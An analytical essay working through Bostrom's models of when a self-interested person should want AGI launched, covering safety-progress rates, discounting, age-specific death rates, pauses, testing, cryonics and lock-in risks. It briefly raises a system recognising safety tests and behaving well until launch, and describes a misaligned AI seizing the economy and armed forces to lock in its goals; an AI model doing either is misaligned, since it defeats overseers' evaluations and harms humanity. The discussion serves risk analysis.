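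Bostrom describes two other ways in which a delay could become permanent. People often fear immediate dangers far more than distant ones, so they might keep postponing the launch. And the people who control the launch might always be too young and healthy to be in a hurry, because a new group takes over before the old one's deadline arrives. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but he worries more about cases where a single dominant developer or an international body decides when to launch.

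The best delay also depends on the assumption that safety work can eventually remove almost all of the risk, and it is shorter if some of the risk can never be removed. Suppose that no research can remove 20 percentage points of a 50% risk, and that the other 30 shrink by 10% a year. The best delay then falls from 9.4 years to 6.7, and the person launches at a risk of 35% instead of 19%.

### What a better life after AGI changes

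So far a year after AGI has been worth the same as a year before it, and distant years have counted fully. When Bostrom adds a yearly discount rate ρ and different qualities of life, the launch threshold becomes the break-even risk from the now-or-never choice, multiplied by a fraction:

launch threshold = break-even risk × (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r)

The fraction divides the sum of the yearly rates of death and impatience by that same sum plus the speed of safety progress. It is below one whenever safety is improving, so a person should demand a lower risk before launching than they would accept if the only choice were to launch now or never.

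The table shows the results for a starting risk of 50%, progress of 10% a year and a 3% discount rate.

| Quality of life after AGI | Break-even risk | Launch threshold | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 44% | 15% | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 72% | 25% | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 94% | 32% | 4.1 years |
| Infinitely good | 100% | 34% | 3.6 years |

Doubling the quality of life after AGI shortens the best delay by more than four years, but raising it from ten times as good to infinitely good shortens the delay by only about six months. The break-even risk can't exceed 100%, so with these figures the launch threshold can't exceed 34%, however good the person expects life after AGI to be.

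If life after AGI would be good enough, the years before it hardly matter, and a self-interested person should simply maximise their chance of reaching it, with some allowance for impatience. When the risk of dying from AGI is 50%, waiting a year lowers that risk by about five percentage points, which far outweighs the small chance of dying from something else that year. Even an extremely optimistic view of life after AGI is therefore no reason to launch immediately at that level of risk.

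Binder derived the rule for this limiting case in a 2021 model on the Effective Altruism Forum, which Bostrom cites. The model weighs the one-off danger of launching superintelligence against the background risk that something else destroys humanity first, and treats success as so valuable that nothing before it matters. The best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing at the same proportional rate as the background risk is reducing humanity's chance of surviving until launch. In symbols, rp/(1 − p) equals the background rate, where p is the risk from launching and r is the rate of safety progress. With a background extinction rate of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10%, the best time to launch is when the risk is about 1%. Replacing the extinction rate with a person's own mortality of 2.5% and discount rate of 3% raises that risk to 34%, the limit in the table.

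### Impatience can favour delay or haste

In the basic model, impatient people should want AGI later. If life after AGI is longer but no better, launching early risks the next few decades for the sake of later centuries, which matter less to people who discount the future. If life after AGI is also better, delay has another disadvantage because it postpones the improvement. The table again uses a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year.

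| Yearly discount rate | Best delay, same quality of life | Best delay, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

Whether impatience shortens or lengthens the best delay also depends on the rate of safety progress. If AGI would make life twice as good, impatience shortens the delay only when safety progress is faster than about 2.4% a year. With a risk of 80% and safety progress of 1% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 22 years to 31. Getting the better life early would mean risking the next few decades at very poor odds, and more impatient people give those decades more weight relative to later years.

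With discounting, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than (m₀ + ρ) × (break-even risk − p). At a 3% discount rate and with no improvement in quality of life, the break-even risk is 44%, so someone who puts the risk of death at 50% should welcome another year for any reduction in risk. If they expect life after AGI to be twice as good, the risk must fall by about 1.2 percentage points to justify the year, almost the same as under the undiscounted rule. Two people can therefore agree on the risk and on how fast research lowers it, but disagree about waiting because one expects a better life after AGI.

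Risk aversion over a whole life lengthens most delays, but only slightly at the level Bostrom considers typical (γ = 0.26). The next table gives some of Bostrom's results for all four versions of the model. "Now" means launching immediately is best.

| Starting risk | Safety progress per year | No discounting, same quality | 3% discount rate, same quality | 3%, life twice as good | 3%, twice as good, risk-averse |
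|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Now | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | Now | 29.1 years | Now | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 80% | None | Now | Never | Never | Never |
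| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31.4 years | 92.9 years | 44.2 years | 46.3 years |

Bostrom's paper mistakenly gives 14.3 years in the last row, the same as for a risk of 80%. A reader who programmed the model noticed that the formula gives about 31.4, which is the figure used here.

When safety progress is at least 10% a year, the best waits under the four versions differ by a few years at most, so people with quite different values should want similar dates. When progress is around 1% a year, the best wait for someone who puts the risk at 50% ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on the version. Most people alive today would die before the longest waits in the table ended, since the average person has only a 15% chance of living another 76 years.

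Risk-averse people also become more willing to launch after a long wait. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone who starts with a 20% risk launches when it reaches 17.9%, while someone who starts with a 99% risk waits more than 14 years and then launches at 21.6%. The second person has already lived those extra years, so they would no longer lose everything if the launch killed them.

These calculations all use the average yearly death rate of 2.5%. A healthy 25-year-old has a much lower death rate, so they should be willing to wait longer.

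### Pausing with the finished system in hand

The yearly rule is reliable when progress is steady or slowing down, but it can fail when progress comes in bursts. Suppose the risk will stay at 50% for five years and then drop to 20%. Judged one year at a time, waiting seems pointless in each of the first few years, yet a person who waits for the drop has about a 71% chance of reaching the long life, compared with 50% today.

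Bostrom's multiphase model divides the wait for AGI in two. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system capable of AGI, and phase 2 is any deliberate pause between then and launch. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers have the finished system to work on. He thinks the length of phase 1 depends mostly on technical difficulty and competition, while company leaders or governments may have more control over phase 2.

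In the model, safety work reduces the remaining risk by 5% or 10% a year during phase 1. The yearly rate rises to 70% for the first 3.6 months of the pause, then falls to 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on, because researchers have already solved the easier problems. One month at the fastest rate removes about 9.5% of the remaining risk, while a month of phase 1 at 10% a year removes less than 1%. After 1.3 years of pausing, about half of the risk that existed at the start of the pause is left.

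The table shows the best length of pause, counted from when the system is finished. It uses the 10% versions of the model, a 3% discount rate, risk aversion and a doubled quality of life. The risks in the top row are for a launch today, before any of this work.

| Time until a finished system exists | 5% risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
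| 5 years | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | No pause | No pause | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Many of the pauses in the table last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because those are the points where Bostrom makes progress slow down, which raises the level of risk needed to justify waiting. Ignoring risk aversion, waiting is worthwhile during the first burst of progress if the risk is above about 3%, and during the following year if it is above 12%. The threshold jumps to 25% once progress falls to 10% a year, and it is 53% at 2% a year. A person whose risk is 18% should therefore wait until progress falls to 10% a year and then launch. Bostrom chose the lengths and speeds of these stages to illustrate the idea, so the table is evidence that pauses tend to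 end when progress slows, but not for a pause of 1.3 years in particular.

He also considers the case where people can shorten phase 1, the time until the finished system exists. If the starting risk is 50% and phase 1 takes five years by default, the best plan is to get the system immediately and then pause for about 4.1 years before launching it. The launch comes more than two years sooner than under the default, but the risk is just under 20% instead of 15%. His advice to reach AGI quickly and slow down before launch is based on this calculation.

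But finishing early doesn't make a late launch any safer in this version of the model. Five years of ordinary progress and 1.3 years of fast progress leave the same risk in either order. Finishing early therefore helps only people who want to launch before those 6.3 years are over. Anyone who would wait the full time gains nothing and lives beside a finished and possibly dangerous system for five years longer.

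In the model, all of the danger comes from the launch, so keeping such a system in a laboratory carries no risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, drops that assumption and separates the danger of advancing to a stronger AI from the danger of running the existing one. A pause stops only the first. A month of pause is worthwhile if mA is greater than w, where m is the safety knowledge gained during the month, A is the total danger still to come and w is the danger of running the current system for that month.

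Early in development, the existing system is fairly harmless and most of the danger lies ahead, so new knowledge provides a lot of protection. Late in development, the existing system is dangerous and less of the total risk lies ahead, so new knowledge helps less. Gan works this out for an 18-month period that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, there is a 75% chance in this scenario that humanity permanently loses control of AI, which need not kill everyone. A 12-month pause at the very beginning, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts this to 15%. Starting the same kind of pause after month 16.7 increases the risk.

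Gan also looks for conditions that would favour a later pause. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the best time to pause is still the beginning. If half of the early knowledge becomes useless as systems change, the best starting time moves only to month 2.1, with almost no gain. If both happen, the best time to start is month 9.2, and the pause cuts the risk to 27% instead of 30%.

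These figures come from one forecasting group's judgements, and Gan says they are not estimates. They still suggest that pausing too late is the worse mistake. Pausing too early loses about three percentage points in the case most favourable to waiting, while leaving the pause to the last few weeks can lose the whole benefit. Bostrom's late pause is the better choice if developers can contain a finished system securely and learn much more from it than from its predecessors. A self-interested person who doubts that developers can contain it should want at least part of the delay to come earlier.

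### Letting tests decide

Choosing a fixed date also means ignoring anything people learn along the way. In the last version of his model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its death risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work lowers the true risk as before, and researchers test the system each time the risk falls by another fifth. The system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk.

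One such test is weak evidence, but it can still change the decision. By the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50% to 40%. If the system passes, the average drops to about 24%, because a dangerous system would have been more likely to fail. If it fails, the average rises to about 64%. The best policy is then to review the evidence after each test, launch if it is good enough, and otherwise keep working.

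If the finished system is five years away and progress is 10% a year, Bostrom finds that the average pause under this testing policy is about five months for a system that started at a 1% risk, 3.1 years for one that started at 50% and 5.6 years for one that started at 99%. A fixed pause would be the same length in all three cases. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 years to 3.0 and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. If the finished system exists from the start, testing instead shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. The wait is shorter because people no longer have to hold back a system that keeps passing tests in case it is one of the dangerous ones.

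A self-interested person could therefore support testing without knowing whether it would bring the launch forward or push it back. The gains in Bostrom's model are small, at most 3.6% in expected utility, which he attributes partly to the model's crude and infrequent tests. He also points out that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. The tests must also measure the real danger. If a system could recognise the tests and behave well until its launch, each pass would bring the launch closer without being evidence that the system was safe.

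## Why age, health and other routes to a longer life matter

Two people can agree on the death risk and the pace of safety work and still want launch dates many years apart, because one of them has fewer years left to live. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. In Bostrom's basic timing formula, the best delay is about 12.7 years for someone who can expect to live another 60 years, 9.4 years for someone with 40 years left, 4.3 years for someone with 20, and four months for someone with ten.

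The person with 60 years left should wait until the risk of death from a launch falls to 13%. The person with ten years left has a 10% chance of dying each year, so they should accept a launch when that risk is 48%. If the risk started at 20%, the person with 60 years left should still wait four years, but anyone with fewer than about 37 years left would do best to launch today.

### Death rates that rise with age

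These figures assume that a person's yearly chance of dying never changes. Bostrom's constant 2.5% would give a 30-year-old a 22% chance of dying before 40 and an 8% chance of reaching 130. At current death rates, only 1.6% of American 30-year-olds die before 40 (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026, *United States Life Tables, 2024*). In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, men reach a yearly death rate of about 2.5% at age 71 and women at 75.

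Bostrom's own figure for the world supports the same conclusion. He counts 62 million deaths a year, which is 0.76% of a population of 8.2 billion and less than a third of 2.5%. Both numbers can be right because people alive today may have 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths will come late, so few die each year now. The 2.5% is an average over a remaining lifetime. It overstates most people's yearly risk of death during the next decade or two of waiting and understates the risk if the wait is much longer.

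The yearly rule needs only a person's chance of dying in the year ahead, so it still works when death rates rise with age. The table uses the American figures from Arias and colleagues, along with a death risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year.

| | Age 25 | Age 55 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected years left | 55.0 | 27.7 | 9.4 |
| Yearly chance of dying, average over the next five years | 0.10% | 0.68% | 5.8% |
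| Fall in the death risk that justifies one more year | None needed | 0.27 points | 2.8 points |
| Best delay if the death rate stayed constant | 12 years | 6.6 years | None |
| Best delay with actual death rates | 26 years | 13 years | 3 years |
| Same, with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good | 13 years | 10 years | 3 years |

The 25-year-old gains slightly by waiting even if safety research achieves nothing. Launching AGI today gives them a 50% chance of living 1,400 years, or 700 years on average. If they wait a year, they have a 0.1% chance of dying first and losing those 700 years, an average loss of about 0.7 years, but they gain one ordinary year. The net gain disappears at about age 32, when their yearly chance of dying passes 0.14%. It also depends on sex. A 25-year-old American man has a 0.16% chance of dying within the year, against 0.06% for a woman, so waiting slightly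 shortens his expected life unless it lowers the risk from AGI by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

Young adults therefore lose most of their reason to hurry. A ten-year delay would raise the 25-year-old's life expectancy from about 700 years to 1,150, and the 55-year-old's to 1,070. It would lower the 80-year-old's to about 510. Old people have a reason to hurry, but even at 80 the best choice is a delay of about three years, whereas the constant-rate formula gives no delay.

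Discounting makes age matter less, because a 3% discount rate is far larger than a young person's annual chance of dying. The effect is clearest when the risk from AGI starts low. If it starts at 5%, a 25-year-old who doesn't discount should wait about 14 years, because research would cut the risk to roughly 1% and they would be unlikely to die in the meantime. With a 3% discount rate and a doubled quality of life, people of all three ages should launch at once.

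The correction also matters to someone who counts everyone alive equally. At a 50% risk and the world's current death rate of 0.76% a year, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.3 percentage points. Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% implies a threshold of 1.2 points. If progress cut the risk by 1% of its current level each year, the first year of waiting would lower it by half a point. That is too little to justify any delay in his undiscounted model, but it is enough at the actual death rate, at least for now, since the threshold would rise as today's population aged.

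Very long delays are worse than his model suggests. With a constant death rate, 15% of people survive a 76-year wait. But a 30-year-old would have to live to 106 to do so, and in the Social Security Administration's life table, fewer than one newborn in 500 reaches that age.

### An earlier model for individuals

In 2023, a pseudonymous forum writer born in 2001 published a model called "Immortality or death by AGI", also titled "My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk". It already used death rates that rise with age, taken from an American life table for men. It used Metaculus, a forecasting site, for the date of AGI, with a median of 2034. The writer used their own estimate of the chance of surviving AGI, which rises the later AGI arrives and levels out at 98%. If people survive, the model gives an 80% chance that they eventually solve ageing, after an average of five more years.

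Simulations then gave the writer's own prospects:

- a 10% chance of dying before AGI
- a 35% chance of dying from AGI
- an 11% chance of surviving AGI in a world that never solves ageing
- a 1% chance of surviving AGI but dying before the solution arrives
- a 43% chance of living to see ageing solved.

People in their twenties and thirties would probably live to see AGI. For anyone born after about 1970, the two most likely outcomes were death from AGI and the option of a very long life. A 22-year-old American man has only about a 2% chance of dying within 11 years, so most of the writer's 10% estimate comes from the possibility that AGI takes many decades.

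The results depend heavily on how pessimistic the writer is about safety. A second version used a median AGI date of 2056 and a death risk that started at 15% and fell to 1% by 2060. The chance of dying from AGI then dropped to between 1% and 4% for most people, and dying before AGI became one of the two most likely outcomes. Both versions are now mainly of historical interest because their forecasts are three years old.

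The writer warned readers not to conclude that they should speed up AGI, and argued that safety work and healthy living would serve even the vast majority of purely selfish people better. The model supports this if people are choosing what society should do. Deaths before AGI lower the writer's prospects by 10 points and AGI itself lowers them by 35, so making AGI safer could help far more than making it arrive sooner. Speeding it up would also expose the survivors to a higher risk of death.

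The argument is weaker as career advice for an egoist. The writer guessed that living carefully could improve a person's chances by about one percentage point, while one person's safety work might lower the risk of extinction by a few millionths. On those numbers, a purely selfish person gains thousands of times more from looking after their health than from doing safety research, though they still benefit if others do it.

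How careful they should be depends on how long they expect to live after AGI. A reply under the post gives the example of a day's skiing, which carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death. Someone who expects a million years of life after AGI would lose about a year of life expectancy by skiing for a day. With Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, the loss is 12 hours, or six if the risk of death from AGI is 50%. Ordinary prudence is enough with Bostrom's figure, but if they expect a million years, almost any dangerous pleasure is not worth the risk.

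### Longer lives without AGI

Anything that keeps people alive longer without AGI means they lose less by waiting for it. If medicine doubled the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 80, their best delay in the basic formula would rise from 9.4 years to about 15, again at a 50% risk and 10% progress.

People could change their minds about when to launch AGI before the treatment arrives. Bostrom imagines them becoming confident that medicine will, within five years, cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%. They might then prefer to launch AGI in 50 years. They would face five years at today's death rates and 45 at a tenth of those rates, which is as dangerous as waiting 9.5 years at today's rates.

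He also adds changing death rates to his model of a pause that starts once the system is finished. The table gives the best pause when that system is five years away and ordinary safety progress is 10% a year. It uses his assumptions of risk aversion and doubled quality of life, and a 3% discount rate except where stated.

| Yearly death rate once the system exists | 20% risk today | 50% | 80% | 95% |
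|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Stays at 2.5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 1.3 years | 6.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Falls to 0.07%, discount rate 1.5% | 3.2 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years | 7.8 years |

Bostrom says the pauses become longer, "but not dramatically so". This understates the change at a 50% risk, where the pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.1. Waiting longer gains little in this model because safety progress slows sharply after the first 6.3 years. People also want AGI for the better quality of life, so they would eventually launch it even if nobody died.

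DaystarEld, a commenter on the paper, objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is. The paper works out what would happen if death rates fell, but its main results leave out that possibility. Another reader correctly answered that the paper covers medical breakthroughs and acknowledges that old and sick people gain most from haste, but this doesn't supply the missing probability. DaystarEld also said the analysis took the viewpoint of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". That description is unkind, but a constant death rate of 2.5% does give everyone the near-term prospects of someone in their seventies.

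The break-even risk depends heavily on c, the chance that a person would reach the same 1,400-year life without AGI. If they don't discount the future, the break-even risk is 97% × (1 − c), which is 73% if c is 25% and 49% if c is 50%. Someone who puts the death risk at 50% would prefer that nobody ever launched AGI only if they thought another route had about an even chance of working. A smaller chance would still be a reason to wait longer.

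Past trends give little support for a high value of c. The Social Security Administration's *2026 Long Range Demographic Assumptions* (2026) project that American death rates will fall by 0.73% a year over the long run, with a range from 0.27% to 1.24%. At the central rate, they would be about 20% lower after 30 years, far less than Bostrom's 90%. A projection of steady improvement can't rule out a breakthrough, but it is a poor basis for a plan that depends on one.

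Narrower AI might provide that breakthrough. One of Bostrom's critics argued that the choice between building superintelligence and giving up hope of great medical progress is a false one, because more limited systems could bring very large benefits without general autonomy. Replying to a different reader, Bostrom agreed that AI short of full superintelligence might speed up longevity medicine. He treated this as another reason to pause late, when the most capable safe tools would be available. But if the useful medical systems arrive well before the dangerous general ones, people could pause earlier and still have those tools.

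He doubts that such systems would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. That is reasonable, but treatments from a superintelligence would face some of the same obstacles, yet his main models lower the death rate on the day of launch. The 2023 model's average lag of five years is more plausible. A comparison of the two routes should allow for delays in both.

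### Preserving the brain

Cryonics is the storage of a dead person's body or brain at very low temperatures, in the hope that future technology can revive them. Some methods also preserve the brain's structure with chemicals such as formaldehyde. If cryonics works, someone who dies before AGI is safely launched may still benefit from it.

The commenter quetzal_rainbow pointed out that Bostrom's argument for accepting a high risk from AGI also supports cryonics. A dying person has almost nothing to lose by trying preservation, even if it will probably fail, and failure wouldn't kill anyone else. Another reader thought it absurd to recommend launching AGI immediately at a 50% risk, with safety progress of 1% a year, if a later superintelligence could probably recover preserved minds.

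Bostrom accepts that progress in cryonics would lengthen the best delay. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that preservation methods have been good enough for decades. But hardly anybody signs up, and he considers the social obstacles formidable. Preservation also interrupts a person's life and relationships, which makes it less attractive than staying alive.

Low uptake is a good reason to leave cryonics out of a calculation for the whole world, but not out of an individual's, since a self-interested person can arrange their own preservation whatever others do. Suppose they think it has a 25% chance of working if a safe launch eventually follows. For Bostrom's average person, the best delay at a 50% risk and 10% progress then rises from 9.4 years to about 12. An 80-year-old would need risk to fall by 2.1 percentage points, rather than 2.8, to justify another year of delay.

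Preservation therefore removes some of the reason to rush AGI. It helps old people most, because they are the most likely to die during a delay, but they would need to be very confident in it before they could expect to lose nothing by waiting. It also protects them only against dying before AGI arrives. Somebody has to maintain the storage for decades, and an AI that killed everyone would presumably leave nobody to revive the dead.

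### Illness, poverty, war and pandemics

Serious illness can justify launching AGI quickly even when the risk is high. A patient with an even chance of dying within the year should want AGI immediately if the risk of it killing them is below about 87%, even if that risk would fall by 10% with each year of delay. At a 50% risk, launching today gives them a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting a year reduces this to about 385, because the launch becomes only slightly safer and half of such patients die first.

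These figures assume that AGI provides a cure immediately. If cures took five years on average, as in the 2023 model, and the patient's condition stayed equally dangerous, the patient would have only about a one-in-five chance of living to receive one. The patient would still prefer an early launch, because they have so little ordinary life to lose.

Poverty also shortens lives. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is smaller when he compares how many years people now alive have left, because poor countries have younger populations, but it doesn't disappear. On average, then, poor people would lose more by waiting for AGI, and they also have less comfortable lives to risk.

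Disadvantage adds little to a young person's risk of dying during a delay. Arias and colleagues' survivor counts imply a yearly death rate of 0.34% for American Indian and Alaska Native people in their late twenties, eight times the rate for Asian Americans. At a 50% death risk from AGI, another year's delay would be worthwhile for them if it lowered that risk by just 0.1 percentage points. By the late fifties, their death rate is 1.6% and the required reduction is about 0.7 points, compared with 0.27 for Americans as a whole.

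War and pandemics threaten the young as much as the old. In his replies, Bostrom says that a large nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of order would be devastating for people alive today, even if humanity later recovered. An aligned superintelligence might help prevent such disasters. He thinks the person-affecting view would favour a much slower approach to AGI if people could become safe both as individuals and as a civilisation.

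One reader put the risk of nuclear annihilation and similar disasters at perhaps 1% a year. If that figure is right and a 25-year-old would die in such a disaster, their yearly chance of dying rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If AGI would also end the danger, their best delay shrinks from 26 years to about 15 or 16. The added 1% is ten times their ordinary risk of death, so how long a delay young people want should depend more on how dangerous they think the world is than on their own health.

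AI that falls just short of AGI could make the wait more dangerous. Bostrom lists new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones, political instability and major war. He thinks that if death rates change suddenly around the arrival of AGI, they are more likely to rise than fall, which favours short pauses once dangerous systems exist. But his model's doubling of the death rate, from 2.5% to 5% a year, is an extreme case. It means about 200 million more deaths a year, over three times the current total from all causes. Even then, the best pause at a 50% risk stays at 1.3 years.

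### Priority for the worst off

No single launch date suits everyone, so a government that could influence the date would have to decide whose interests count for more. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch than counting everyone's interests equally would, because the worst off include the poor, who have less to lose, and the old and sick, who may die before a launch becomes safer.

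With a 50% risk and 10% progress, a ten-year delay gives a 25-year-old about 450 more expected years and takes about 190 from an 80-year-old. The delay is worthwhile if both people's years count equally, but not if priority for the older person makes their years count more than about 2.4 times as much.

It isn't obvious that older people are worse off than younger people. They have fewer years left, which Bostrom considers a plausible measure of being worse off, but they have also already lived many more years. Bostrom rejects that as a reason to favour the young. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will each die at age 30 unless they receive a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks their claims to it are equal, or that the 20-year-old's is stronger.

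Judging people by the total length of their lives fits that example, because both patients would otherwise die at the same age. Bostrom suggests that, in rich countries, this measure also favours an earlier launch. He says that if life expectancy keeps rising as it has, people who are now about 80 may have the shortest total lives, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress.

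American figures don't support this. At current death rates, a 25-year-old can expect to live to 80 and an 80-year-old to 89, because the 80-year-old has already survived the risks of dying younger. Medical progress would have to add more than nine years to the younger person's life to reverse the order, but under the Social Security Administration's central assumption it would add about four. On this measure the young are worse off, and giving them priority favours delay. Bostrom considers poorer countries harder to judge, because many children there die in infancy while those who survive can expect much longer lives.

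He also identifies the worst off by how they would fare without AGI. A prioritarian could instead look at how people fare after AGI is launched. If the launch failed, a child of five would have had one of the shortest lives, and preventing that would deserve special weight. The case for speed is strongest for poor and sick people who would soon die without AGI and would receive treatment after a successful launch. It doesn't extend to poor children, who can wait longest for AGI and would lose the most years if the launch failed.

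## Extinction and lock-in are different risks to the person

So far we have assumed that launching AGI either kills the person at once or gives them a longer and perhaps better life. But estimates of AI risk often cover more than death. Someone who puts the chance of an "existential catastrophe" from AI at 60% may be including many futures in which nobody dies. A self-interested person who treats that 60% as their own risk of death could be badly wrong about when they should want AGI.

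### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his definition of it as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His better-known 2012 definition also covers extinction and the permanent loss of most of that potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

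Either definition can apply even if nobody dies. Suppose an AI takes control of the universe beyond Earth and permanently keeps humanity on Earth, healthy and comfortable. Everyone now alive might live better than they do today, but humanity would have lost nearly all its potential. Bostrom later listed two other ways to lose that potential without dying out. In permanent stagnation, civilisation never gets close to the technology it could have had. In a flawed realisation, it develops that technology, but in a flawed form that nobody can fix.

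A disaster can also kill a person without being an existential catastrophe. If AI killed half of humanity and the survivors rebuilt, a randomly chosen person would have had a 50% chance of dying, but humanity would have kept its long-term potential. A person's risk of dying from AI can therefore be higher or lower than the risk of an existential catastrophe.

Philosophers still disagree about exactly how to define an existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define it by the potential that humanity loses or by the fall in the future's expected value. The forum post *Existential risk is badly named* proposes separate categories for extinction, collapse, flawed realisation and stagnation, because the first two are bad on many more moral theories than the other two are. Separate categories would help a self-interested person, but they would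 also need to know how people now alive would fare in each case.

### How a lock-in could begin and why it could last

A lock-in is a state of the world that people can no longer change. *What is lock-in?*, a post that collects several definitions, includes one by the physicist Jess Riedel, in which a single AGI-based power is at the top of the world order and its values never change.

A misaligned AI could create a lock-in by taking control of the economy and the armed forces and then pursuing its own goals. People could also create one if a government, a company or a small group controlled the first AGI that reliably obeys orders, and used it to seize power and keep it. Better alignment research makes a takeover by the AI less likely, but does nothing by itself to stop people from using an obedient AI to take over.

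Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could make such rule last far longer than any regime in history. In their forum summary, they claim that institutions built on AGI could preserve a detailed statement of almost any values and competently pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

They argue that the institution has to do three things. It has to preserve information about what its founders wanted, which computers can do by keeping many identical copies and correcting errors. It has to carry out those intentions, which it could do by using AGI workers instead of human officials, who might reinterpret or disobey them. And it has to prevent disruption. Past institutions have become unstable for reasons that include foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social changes that favour new values.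 But an AGI doesn't age, a world government has no foreign enemies, and a regime that can watch everyone could suppress new values before they spread.

This is an argument that lock-in would be feasible, and it leaves open how likely lock-in is. *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, called its author's earlier treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues have since written one, but their claim about trillions of years is far beyond what experience could confirm.

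Lock-in doesn't have to last trillions of years to matter to a self-interested person. A regime that outlasts their own life is permanent for them, and the Soviet Union lasted for nearly 70 years without AGI. If the regime cured ageing, its subjects could live under it for centuries.

### Four outcomes for people now alive

A person who starts with an estimate of catastrophe risk can divide it into four probabilities:

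- d, that they die
- g, that they live at least as well as today, although humanity loses its potential
- b, that they live in worse conditions than today, but still prefer life to death
- w, that they suffer a fate worse than death

These add up to the catastrophe risk, C. Let A be the value to them of life after a successful launch, and let G, B and W be the values of the three kinds of life under a lock-in. Death counts as zero and W is negative. The expected value of launching is then:

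(1 − C) × A + d × 0 + g × G + b × B + w × W

The same sum can be written as A × (1 − D), where D is an effective death risk:

D = d + g × (1 − G/A) + b × (1 − B/A) + w × (1 − W/A)

Each outcome is measured in deaths, by the share of the value of life with aligned AI that the person would miss. A lock-in as good as that life adds nothing to D, a life worth half as much counts as half a death, and a fate worse than death counts as more than one death. D can then replace the death risk in the earlier formulas for the break-even risk and the launch threshold.

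Suppose the catastrophe risk is 60% and half of it is death. The person then has a 40% chance of a successful launch, a 30% chance of dying and a 30% chance of living under a lock-in. As in earlier examples, they discount the future at 3% a year and compare 40 ordinary years with 1,400 that are twice as good. In present years of ordinary life, never launching is worth 18.2 and a successful launch is worth 65.1. If a life under the lock-in is worth L, launching today is worth:

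0.4 × 65.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × L = 26.0 + 0.3L

The table shows what happens as L falls. The last two columns give the results if each year of safety work removes 10% of the risk of death and 10% of the risk of lock-in.

| Life under the lock-in | Its value, L | Effective death risk | Value of launching today | Best delay | Catastrophe risk at the best launch date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good and as long as with aligned AI | 65.1 | 30% | 45.6 | 1.8 years | 49% |
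| Like life today | 18.2 | 52% | 31.5 | 7.0 years | 29% |
| No better than death | 0 | 60% | 26.0 | 8.4 years | 25% |
| As bad as life today is good | −18.2 | 68% | 20.6 | 9.7 years | 22% |
| As bad as life with aligned AI is good | −65.1 | 90% | 6.5 | 12.3 years | 16% |
| Ten times worse than that | −651 | 360% | −169 | 25.4 years | 4% |

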